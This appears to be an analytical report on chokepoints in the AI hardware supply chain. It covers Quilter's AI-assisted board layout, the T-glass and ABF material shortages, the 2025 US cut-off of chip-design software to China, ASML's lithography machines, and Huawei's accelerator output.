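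Quilter trains its software by reinforcement learning, as Google does with AlphaChip, but the software gets its feedback from whether a layout meets electrical, thermal and manufacturing limits. It uses no language model, unlike the tools that OpenAI used for Jalapeño. In VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer*, Quilter's chief executive, Sergiy Nesterenko, said the company also avoided training on human layouts, partly because they contain so many mistakes.

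A project goes through these steps:

1. An engineer supplies the wiring diagram, fixes the parts that can't move, such as connectors, and marks a region for each group of components.
2. The software lists the paired traces, high-current wires and other special cases it has recognized, and the engineer corrects the list.
3. The software produces several complete layouts.
4. The engineer chooses one. For the baseboard, Quilter's team passed over a layout with about 99% of its connections complete and took one with 98.4%, because its wider traces were easier to manufacture.
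5. The engineer finishes the layout by hand.

The 38.5 hours cover only the last step, with 12 hours for the baseboard and 26.5 for the module. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) attributes much of this time to fixing signal timing, because the software had ignored the time a signal spends inside a via. The engineers also wanted larger power areas and had to move traces and components to make room.

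The comparison with 428 hours overstates the software's advantage, especially on the module. Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that people fixed the module's components in the positions they had on an existing board by the chipmaker NXP, and drew some of the densest traces, which lead out from under the chips. The software's early attempts completed only 60 to 70% of the connections, so Quilter ran it every night and improved the program between runs. The 38.5 hours leave out that development work. The finished module still needed traces as narrow as 0.05 millimeters, compared with about 0.08 on NXP's original. The often-quoted 27 hours of computing covers only the baseboard, and the module took another 15 hours.

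The baseboard is a fairer test. The software arranged just over 500 components within the regions the engineer had marked, and 12 hours of finishing work replaced a quoted 238 hours. The project still had one advantage over most new ones. Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) notes that the team kept NXP's wiring diagram unchanged, so it didn't risk the design errors that can stop a new board from working.

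Quilter had not yet tested the computer's PCIe connection (a fast link for add-on devices), its radio interference or its long-term reliability. It has shown that its software can save weeks on a moderately complex board, but not that the board is ready for sale.

### The distance to an AI server board

Sierra Circuits, which manufactured Quilter's boards, says an AI server's main board typically has 24 to more than 40 layers. Some Rubin boards have up to 104 layers, according to TrendForce's *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs* (2025).

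| | Quilter's computer | AI server boards |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 24 to over 40, in some cases up to 104 |
| Power | A few watts | About 4,800 watts for Rubin's main board |
| Signal speed | 3 billion transfers per second (memory) | 64 billion bits per second over half a meter |

In December 2025, Quilter's software could handle boards with up to about 10,000 pins and signals up to about 10 gigahertz. The most complex boards have over 100,000 connections, and Rubin's signals, which carry 64 billion bits per second, alternate at up to 16 gigahertz. Nesterenko acknowledged that on some boards the software wouldn't finish enough of the layout to make the cleanup worthwhile.

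The range of layout work that AI tools can do is growing. In 2026, Quilter released a trial version of a feature that draws the traces leading out from under a chip, which people had partly done by hand on the module, according to COTS Journal's *Automated BGA Fanout Headlines Quilter's 2026 Releases*. For now, the company is concentrating on test boards and other hardware where speed matters more than complexity. Test boards can still affect accelerators indirectly, because engineers need them to test new chips.

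### Making and filling the board

A board factory starts with laminate, which is resin-soaked glass cloth with copper foil on both sides. The factory first prints the circuit pattern with light, as on a wafer, then etches away the copper between the traces. It then uses cameras to check each layer against the design file, since nobody can repair an inner layer once it is sealed inside the board.

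The factory presses the layers together, drills holes through them and plates the holes with copper. Dense boards go through these steps several times, so a fault in a late round can ruin all the earlier work.

Assembly is more automated. One machine prints solder paste onto the board, another places the components, an oven melts the solder, and cameras check the result. Traditional inspection machines follow fixed rules and flag many harmless marks, so manufacturers use narrow machine learning to separate these from real faults. Without these models, people would have to look at more of the flagged images.

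The American company CircuitHub also uses machine learning models, along with AI agents and conventional optimization software, to coordinate the machines in its factory, where levitating platforms move boards between stations. This lets it make many designs at once without resetting a production line. TechRadar's *This American factory claims to beat Chinese PCB suppliers on speed* reports the company's own example, in which five boards cost $630 and arrived in four days, against about $465 and nine days from Shenzhen. Without the models, CircuitHub would lose some of its advantage on small orders, but a maker of AI servers needs thousands of identical boards, so resetting a line matters much less to it.

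### The cloth and the film

Manufacturers put a small, dense board called a substrate between an accelerator and the main board, because the accelerator's contacts are micrometers apart while the main board's traces are hundreds of micrometers apart or more. The substrate has a stiff core of glass cloth and resin. Manufacturers build up layers of copper wiring, separated by an insulating film, on both sides of the core.

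The core has to stay flat. Silicon expands very little when it heats up, and if the substrate expands much more, the package warps and connections can break. Manufacturers therefore use a cloth called T-glass, which expands by about 2.8 millionths of its length per degree, close to silicon's rate. Its main producer is the Japanese company Nittobo. The larger circuit board uses different cloths, chosen because they absorb less of the signal, and these are scarce too.

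Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* puts Nittobo's share of T-glass at about 90%. Capacity figures from the research firm Prismark, published in ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*, imply a share of about 60% in early 2026. Four companies in Taiwan and China hold most of the rest. Both figures may be right, because rivals have struggled to make enough usable cloth and the large AI companies have insisted on Nittobo's. A rival's capacity adds little to the supply until Nvidia or Google approves its cloth.

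New production is slow to start. The furnaces run at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, and the factory then has to spin the glass into yarn and weave it into very thin cloth. By late 2025, Nittobo had committed money to an expansion in Fukushima, but the extra cloth won't reach the market until mid-2027. In November 2026, Nittobo added ¥20 billion (about $127 million) to its plans, as Li (2026) reported in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. It expects to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029. Prismark still predicted that the shortage of Nittobo's cloth would widen in 2028, though rivals' expansion could ease the shortage across the market.

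The film, called Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), is made by Ajinomoto, a company better known for food seasoning. Ajinomoto has a reported share of over 95% of the market. It said in June 2026 that it could meet demand through 2030, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Goldman Sachs expects supply of ABF substrates to fall 42% short of demand in 2028. These forecasts may not conflict, because Goldman's covers finished substrates, which could run short for lack of factories or glass cloth even if there is enough film.

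Three Chinese companies are developing substitutes. Huazheng New Material's film is the most advanced and has reportedly passed reliability tests in Huawei's AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* describes a Huazheng production line running at its full capacity of 3 million square meters a year, and a second line due at the end of 2026 that would double this. Ajinomoto makes about 2 million square meters a month, so the two lines together would equal a quarter of its output. But if Huazheng already sold 3 million square meters of equivalent film a year, Ajinomoto's share would be below 90%. Either the reported figures are wrong, or much of Huazheng's film goes into less demanding products.

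| | Low-expansion glass cloth | Build-up film |
|---|---|---|
| Leading maker | Nittobo, about 90% of supply | Ajinomoto, over 95% of supply |
| Alternatives | Four main rivals with substantial capacity but weaker quality | Three Chinese films in testing or early production |
| Leader's expansion | More cloth from mid-2027, 3.6 times fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029 | 50% more by 2030, new plant in 2032 |

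Nittobo would probably be easier to replace. Its rivals already have furnaces, looms and some customers, so if they improved their quality and chip companies relaxed their standards, they might fill much of the gap in two or three years. Replacing Ajinomoto could take longer. Ajinomoto plans to start building its next film plant in 2028 and open it in 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). In an emergency, another company could build faster, but it would also have to learn to make the film. The Chinese substitutes could shorten the wait if Western chip companies accepted them.

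### Losing the software or the materials

If Quilter's software disappeared, its customers would go back to human designers, and AI servers would hardly be affected. Tony Fadell, an investor in Quilter who led development of the iPod at Apple, told VentureBeat that people still make the best boards by hand. Human designers would need four to eight weeks for a moderately complex board and about three months for a computer like Quilter's.

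As in chip design, returning to manual layout will become harder if companies stop training specialists. Quilter predicts that within five years, manual layout will seem as outdated as translating a program into machine code by hand. Complex server boards would then be the hardest to lay out by hand again, because they need the most experienced people.

Server makers also have some choice of board materials. Nvidia considered quartz cloth for two of Rubin's boards, then looked into going back to ordinary glass cloth because quartz is expensive and hard to process. It could also return to the cables from its previous generation, but this would slow assembly and damage more parts.

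Manufacturers have much less choice with the substrate. If Nittobo or Ajinomoto stopped deliveries, accelerator production would continue for a while on cloth, film and substrates already in the supply chain. Stocks of T-glass are probably thin after the long shortage, so production could fall sharply within a quarter. Manufacturers could use ordinary glass in smaller packages, but large accelerators made with it would probably warp. Losing the film would also affect products well beyond AI, because nearly every high-end processor needs it. Products other than servers and networking equipment take 30% of Ajinomoto's film.

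Stopping accelerator production would help other buyers of these materials. Laminate makers have been shifting capacity to AI products, which has reduced the supply of the standard laminate used in ordinary electronics. *Global shortage of glass fiber cloth continues* (Goh, 2026) reported that delivery times for two major brands of this laminate had grown from three days to about four weeks by March 2026. Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026) reported in November that conditions had tightened further and that prices had risen every month since September.

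## The 2025 cut-off of chip-design software to China

In May 2025, the US government cut China off from electronic design automation (EDA) software, one of chipmaking's basic tools, by telling the three companies that dominate the market to stop supplying it there without a license. It withdrew the order about six weeks later. EDA software is mostly conventional, but AI design agents also depend on it.

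### Why three companies were enough

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens held 32%, 29% and 13% of the world market for chip-design software in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Together they had over 70% of the Chinese market, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025) that cited the state news agency Xinhua. TrendForce's *China's EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) estimates that China met only a little over 10% of its own needs.

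New suppliers struggle to enter the market because EDA tools have to work with each fab's manufacturing process. A fab gives designers a process design kit, a set of files describing its transistors and wiring and the rules for drawing them. Each new manufacturing generation needs a new kit and versions of the tools that work with it, which the established companies develop alongside the fabs. In mid-2025, Cadence already had certified tools for N2P and A16, two of TSMC's newest processes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* reports that chipmakers trust a tool only after years of development and thousands of tape-outs. Chinese suppliers get less practice because China's fabs lag behind.

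US law also reaches all three companies. Siemens is German, but its EDA business belongs to an American subsidiary.

### The order and its withdrawal

Cadence and Siemens received letters from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on May 23, 2025, and Synopsys received one on May 29 (Synopsys, 2025). According to the law firm Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, Cadence's letter required a license to supply electronic design automation (EDA) software or related technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. The Bureau cited the risk of military use.

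The US government used an "is informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it. Such letters usually restrict sales to particular customers, and Kirkland's lawyers considered it novel for one to cover all of China. The letter let the government act without publishing a rule or consulting the industry.

The companies could still apply for licenses, but they stopped almost all their business in China. On May 30, Synopsys told its staff there to halt sales, deliveries and new orders, including those for foreign companies' employees at Chinese sites. It also shut Chinese customers out of its support website, SolvNetPlus. Tony Hemmelgarn, who runs Siemens' software business, wrote in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) that Siemens had restricted access to everything the letter covered.

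Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* attributes this caution to a lack of guidance about what the companies were still allowed to do. The companies also knew that a mistake could be expensive. In July, Cadence agreed to pay about $141 million to settle US investigations into roughly $45 million of sales to China between 2015 and 2021.

The order was part of a trade dispute. China had been slow to approve exports of rare earths, metals that industry and arms makers need, and Washington thought this violated the spirit of a truce agreed in Geneva, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). Presidents Trump and Xi spoke on June 5, and some Chinese engineers could soon log in to the support sites again. Trade talks in London that month didn't immediately end the restrictions. Around the same time, Synopsys resumed sales of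 circuit designs and testing hardware to existing customers, but not of its main EDA tools, as Mo and Goh reported for Reuters.

The government withdrew all three letters by July 2. Under the deal, the US allowed exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines, and China promised faster permits for critical minerals. China also had leverage because Synopsys needed the Chinese antitrust regulator to approve its $35 billion takeover of the simulation company Ansys. The regulator reportedly delayed its approval while the restrictions lasted. Synopsys completed the takeover on July 17.

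Ning (2025), in *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, reported that Chinese companies on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, still needed individual licenses after the US lifted the curbs, and that the relief covered only software for 28-nanometer and older processes. The software companies mentioned no 28-nanometer limit, and Siemens said it had restored full access.

### What customers kept

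The order did not affect software that Chinese customers had already installed. It stopped new sales and the services that keep the tools up to date:

| | While the order was in force | If it had lasted for years |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Kept working | Would stop without a valid license key |
| License keys | Valid until the yearly renewal | Renewals uncertain, then none after the contract ended |
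| Updates and patches | Unavailable | Tools would fall behind new manufacturing processes |
| Technical support | Website closed, then partly reopened | Little or no help with difficult designs |
| Ready-made circuit designs | Old downloads usable, new sales resumed in June | Old downloads would become outdated if sales stopped again |

How soon customers lost their tools under the order would have depended on whether they could still get new license keys. Synopsys's contracts typically run for two to three and a half years, but the company issues a new key each year. TrendForce, citing the Chinese website Mydrivers, expected customers to receive new keys until their contracts expired. It is unclear whether US officials would have allowed this. If they had treated a new key as a prohibited service, customers would have started losing their tools sooner, since about one key in nine comes up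 for renewal in any 40 days.

Even on the generous reading, the number of customers without tools would have grown steadily. If contracts expire at an even rate, 3 to 5% would have ended during the 40 days between the first letters and the withdrawal. Without the withdrawal, the share would have reached 29 to 50% after one year and 100% after three and a half years.

Customers planning a chip for a new process would have had trouble earlier, because their tools would have needed updates to support it. They could still have designed for processes the tools already supported. In June 2025, Wccftech's *Xiaomi Cannot Develop A Future In-House XRING Chipset Using TSMC’s 2nm Process* (2025) predicted that without updates the phone maker Xiaomi would be stuck at 3 nanometers.

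### Effects on Chinese designers

According to TipRanks' *Xiaomi among tech groups to be hardest hit*, the Financial Times named Xiaomi, Lenovo and Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware, as companies that used American EDA software and had TSMC make their chips. It was unclear how the order would affect Alibaba and Baidu, which also design chips. These were forecasts, and there is no public evidence that any of the five companies delayed or canceled a chip because of the order. Xiaomi had already finished designing its 3-nanometer chip, which it launched shortly before the letters went out.

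The suppliers' accounts give a rough idea of the effect on the whole country. In its earnings call for the quarter ending in July, Synopsys (2025) reported that revenue from ready-made circuit designs had fallen 8% to $428 million. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, partly blamed the restrictions, which he said had disrupted the start of new chip projects in China. Customers were unsure whether to sign multi-year contracts, and whether they could finish and tape out a chip once they had started it. Ghazi said these doubts outlasted the restrictions.

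He also blamed problems at a large chip manufacturer and some of Synopsys's own decisions. An analyst on the call estimated the shortfall against expectations at about $120 million, mostly from China and the manufacturer together, so the restrictions alone cost less than that.

Cadence was hardly affected. *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that China's share of its revenue fell from 11% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, and two percentage points of second-quarter revenue is about $25 million. Cadence's sales of ready-made circuit designs grew by more than 25%, which suggests that Synopsys's problems were largely specific to Synopsys. By July, Cadence expected its Chinese sales for the whole year to be slightly higher than in 2024.

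### What six weeks can show

A chip project usually lasts one to three years, so 40 days is 4% to 11% of it. Most engineers could keep working with the software they had. The order would have caused immediate trouble mainly for teams that needed a new tool, a software fix or a supplier's help just before tape-out.

Chinese companies may also have stocked up on software updates and circuit designs, since the US had been tightening its chip controls for years. And because the two governments were already negotiating, the companies could reasonably wait a few weeks before making expensive changes.

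The small losses are therefore weak evidence about a permanent cut-off. The episode is better evidence about the suppliers and about customers' trust. The suppliers stopped selling within days, and Ghazi's customers hesitated to start new projects even after the software was available again.

### The search for substitutes

China had been working on replacements for years. According to TrendForce, Huawei and local EDA companies had finished testing a set of tools for 14-nanometer and older chips by 2023. Other reports from June 2025 put the limit of Chinese tools at 7 nanometers. Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*, citing DIGITIMES, reported that Chinese companies kept speeding up their tests of tools from local suppliers Empyrean and Xpeedic even after the support websites reopened.

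A year later, Chinese suppliers had made progress with analog circuits and with physical verification, which checks a finished layout against the fab's rules. But for advanced digital chips, such as AI accelerators, none had a complete set of tools that could compete with the American ones. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware cited an estimate that the big three still held over 80% of the Chinese market. Xinhua's figure the year before was over 70%, though the two estimates may not count the same things. There is no sign that the three companies lost much business to Chinese rivals.

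Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier, is buying companies to complete its range of design tools. In November 2026, it planned to pay about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million) for a controlling stake in Easy-Logic, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition* (Li, 2026). Easy-Logic specializes in logic optimization, which rewrites a circuit to do the same job with fewer or faster gates. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) lists placement and routing, and verification, as two other gaps that Empyrean's recent deals target. Both are central steps in designing a digital chip, so the deals also show how much Empyrean was missing.

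TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Huawei had linked software from several Chinese developers into a working chain and tested it on a real chip project. The tools had to be linked because individual tools are of little use if they can't exchange files. Still, one project is far less testing than the American tools have had through thousands of tape-outs.

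Another Huawei-linked company, Qiyunfang, said in October 2025 that over 20,000 engineers in China were using its software. Xataka notes that nobody has independently verified the number. Even if it is correct, these engineers may use Qiyunfang's software for a few tasks and American tools for the rest.

Chinese software for optical proximity correction, the calculation used to make TSMC's masks, seems to be in a worse state. The Chinese company SEIDA, led by a former Siemens EDA employee, promised such software for early 2024. Xataka found no later news of it.

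Huawei also hopes to avoid some of the hardest manufacturing problems by folding a chip's logic into several vertical layers. It aims to match the density of 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031 without the EUV lithography machines that export controls keep out of China. Conventional tools lay out each layer separately, so researchers at Peking University built a prototype that designs all the layers together. In early tests on open-source circuits, it shortened the wiring by 30%. Empyrean has introduced a tool for checking such three-dimensional designs. Analysts still expected Chinese suppliers to find it hard to catch up with their US rivals, according to *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026).

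### Catching up with AI agents

Chinese EDA companies are adding design agents too. PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) reports Empyrean's claim that agents cut one task from four weeks to one. In the fall of 2026, Empyrean introduced a family of agents based on Chinese open-source models. Conventional software checks their designs, as it does for the American products.

According to Empyrean's figures in 聯合新聞網's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道*, adjusting an analog circuit design and drawing its layout now takes less than a day instead of weeks or months. Empyrean's digital agent designed over 200 new standard cells for an open-source processor, 118 of which improved the result. The processor's maximum clock speed rose from 1.81 to 1.83 GHz, or about 1%. This digital gain is small, but it is more relevant to AI accelerators than the analog result.

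These agents won't close the gap by themselves, because Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell them too. An agent also can't find errors that its checking software misses, so weak Chinese checking tools would hold back even a very good model. AI may help more by writing the missing EDA programs, but Chinese suppliers would still need data from advanced fabs and enough finished chips to convince customers that the programs work.

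### What a lasting order would mean for a halt

If the US had never withdrawn the letters, between 43 and 75% of the contracts would have expired by late November 2026, 18 months after it sent them. Chinese designers of older kinds of chip could probably have switched to local tools. Designers of advanced accelerators would have had no equivalent replacement, though Chinese suppliers would have had more customers and money to develop one.

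Governments that wanted to halt the development of new AI chips could use the same method. It needs only a few suppliers that fear penalties, and it stops new sales within days. But it would not affect existing chips or finished designs, and new designs would stop only gradually, as licenses expired and tools became outdated. Phone chips and AI accelerators need much the same design software, so the order would also have to distinguish AI chips from others, which the 2025 letters did not do.

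Suppliers could make a future cut-off work faster by issuing license keys that expire every month. However, this would give customers who remember the 2025 cut-off even more reason to switch to a Chinese supplier, whose software the US couldn't withdraw.

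## ASML's lithography machines and China's attempt to replace them

A country that wants to make AI chips on its own needs lithography machines as well as design software. Customers of ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, rely on it for parts, engineers and software long after the sale. Little of this dependence involves AI, but it gives governments a way to restrict AI hardware. China is trying to end its dependence on ASML.

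### How an EUV machine works

No ordinary lamp or laser gives enough EUV light, so the machine makes it from tin:

1. A nozzle shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum chamber.
2. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror collects the light, and more mirrors direct it onto the mask.
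4. The mask reflects the light in the pattern of the circuit. Further mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer.
5. The mask and the wafer move in step while a narrow strip of light sweeps across them. Then the wafer moves on to the next area.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine uses a vacuum, and mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. The light source therefore has to be very strong.

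AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 companies in ASML's supply network. Some of these companies led the world in their field before EUV work began, such as the German companies Trumpf, which makes the lasers, and Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. A rival can't simply buy the same parts, because ASML's contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. ASML also bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013, and it owns 24.9% of Zeiss's mirror-making subsidiary, which works only for ASML.

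A rival would also need a lot of time and money. Commercial development of EUV machines began in 1997, and chipmakers first used them in production in 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon never brought an EUV machine to market.

ASML also has about 99% of the market for the next best type, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use the older 193-nanometer light, with a layer of water that helps focus it.

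### The computing inside

Each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below to within a nanometer or two. Before exposing a wafer, the machine measures marks that earlier steps left on it. Software then fits a formula to the errors, which in its simplest form is:

*sideways error = shift + stretch × x − rotation × y*

Here *x* and *y* are the distances from the wafer's center. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, so a wafer that is a tenth of a degree too warm stretches by 0.26 millionths. At the edge, 150 millimeters from the center, the pattern would be 39 nanometers out of place, several times the width of the finest lines. The software estimates the stretch from the marks and spaces the exposures to match. Real machines add terms for less regular distortions.

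Other sensors map the wafer's height, and the machine raises and tilts the wafer to keep it in focus. The mirrors warm up and deform as they absorb light, so the software predicts the deformation and corrects for it.

These calculations are mostly regression and physics, which run on ordinary computers. It isn't publicly known how much machine learning ASML has added to them. Machine learning could help choose which marks to trust, for example, or help predict faults. For maintenance, ASML's *Customer support* mentions "deterministic diagnostics and other predictive methods", and "deterministic" suggests fixed rules. If ASML removed every trained model, layers might line up slightly less well, but the machines would probably still print.

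### Parts, engineers and software

ASML has about 10,000 customer-support employees. It keeps spare parts near its customers and says it meets over 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. Customers pay for this because a stopped machine can cost them thousands of euros a minute. According to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*, lithography machines need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and repairs, and other service companies would struggle to take over because the work involves proprietary software and precision components.

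Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint contracts. They still depend on ASML for parts.

### Disabling the machines remotely

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. According to Bloomberg, ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described this ability as part of regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", without saying how.

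Neither company seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remote shutdown since. In June 2026, ASML had to explain how closely it can track its machines, after Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared an EUV machine had reached China. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) quotes the company's reply that it had never shipped one there, nor any part specially designed for one. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports a further argument, that the machines need such constant servicing that none could run without ASML's knowledge. This is plausible for a machine that is making chips, but it would not apply to one that engineers had taken apart to study.

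A remote command would also fail if an invader, or a fab owner in a dispute with ASML, cut the fab's connection to the outside world. Withholding parts would be slower but harder to evade.

Like closing the leading fabs, either method would stop far more than AI chips.

### How long a machine runs without ASML

Nobody has ever tried to run an advanced machine without the company's help, according to a Reuters article in BusinessLive (2024), so all the estimates are guesses:

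| Machine | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Stops "quickly" without spare parts | Bloomberg's anonymous sources |
| Immersion DUV | Declines over weeks or months | Paul Triolo, a US expert on China's technology sector |
| DUV machines in China | Yields fall within 12 to 18 months | IO+, which gives no basis |

The last two may be compatible, because a machine can lose precision gradually while the fab still gets enough working chips from it. Chinese engineers know how to operate their DUV machines, and they could repair some parts or take replacements from other machines. But there are no known substitutes for the specialized lenses and lasers. A fab with many machines would probably lose them one by one as these parts failed. EUV machines are likely to fail sooner, since they are more complex and need more frequent upkeep.

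A US bill, the MATCH Act, might test these guesses. Under current rules, ASML may do basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that improve performance much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The bill, introduced in April 2026, would end all servicing there. It would give the Netherlands and other allies 150 days to match US restrictions, after which Washington could extend its own rules to foreign machines that contain US technology.

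The Dutch government has rejected the US MATCH Act, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported in November. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China. Critics of the bill also warn that Chinese companies would respond by taking apart and copying their machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### Making advanced chips on older machines

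In 2019, under US pressure, the Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese companies bought DUV machines instead, spending over $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 ASML machines are thought to be running in China.

A fab can make patterns too fine for a single DUV exposure by splitting a layer across two or more masks and exposing the wafer once through each, so that the lines from one exposure fall between those from another. Every extra exposure takes time, costs money and has to line up with the others.

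SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes its best chips this way. Its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC needs eight months to make a chip that would take TSMC three.

Other chipmakers could also fall back on repeated exposure if they lost their EUV machines. TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips in 2018 without EUV, so it could return to roughly that level if it still had enough DUV machines. If ASML stopped supporting both types, chipmakers would have no fallback, because Nikon makes only about 1% of immersion machines.

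SMIC doesn't publish its yield. Epoch AI illustrates the problem by assuming that 70% of the dies (single pieces of silicon) work for a phone processor of 137 square millimeters. At the same density of defects, the yield for a larger die is:

*share that works = 0.7^(area / 137)*

Only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used smaller dies in its newer Ascend 950 accelerator. The older Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, while the 950 has two of about 400. By the formula, shrinking the dies raises the yield from about 18% to 35%.

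### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their memory comes from several sources:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
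| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. This comparison uses theoretical speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

HBM limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's fabs do. At a 35% yield, a wafer would give about 50 working Ascend 950 dies, so the year's 1.07 million chips of that type would take about 43,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even at half the yield, the dies would take less than two months of that capacity, although SMIC also needs it for other products and customers.

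HBM will become scarcer for Huawei before it becomes easier to get. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Even the figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may be too high. They would need nearly a million stacks, and in November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of this type of memory, was reportedly in trial production of HBM3E. Huawei says it uses its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

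Faster chip design won't solve this, because Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 960, will need HBM too. Huawei now plans to have it ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*.

### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. TrendForce (2026) identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. According to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*, the company plans to make five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, and they are expected to be used for older kinds of chip. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five planned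 for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year.

A usable Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen, coordinated by Huawei, had completed a prototype in early 2025 (summarized in Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). Former ASML engineers worked on the machine, which fills nearly a whole factory floor and contains parts from older ASML machines. It produces EUV light, but TrendForce wrote in September 2026 that it had yet to make a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

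China's obstacles include its mirrors, which are still less accurate than those from Zeiss, and the power of its light sources. In the fall of 2026, the Chinese company Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV source at a Shanghai trade fair. According to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), one of the company's models produces just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. If printing speed rises in proportion to power, a 15-watt source would expose wafers at about 6% of the speed of a 250-watt one. Staff at the fair expected series production to take another three to five years.

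CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution about such Chinese announcements because rumors of domestic advances have repeatedly proved false. The Shenzhen prototype is better supported because the account came from people involved in a secret project, not from a company promoting itself. But the prototype, which can generate light, is still far from being able to print millions of chips.

### When China could do without ASML

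Forecasts range from 2028 to the 2040s, largely because they refer to different achievements:

| Forecaster | Older DUV machines | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | No date given | 2028, first working chips |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | No date given | 2030, first working chips |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | By 2030, fully Chinese | By 2030, pre-commercial |
| UBS, an investment bank | 2028 to 2031, volume production | About a decade away |
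| AI Futures Project | Mid-2030s, 7-nanometer chips at scale | Late 2030s, 5-nanometer chips at scale |

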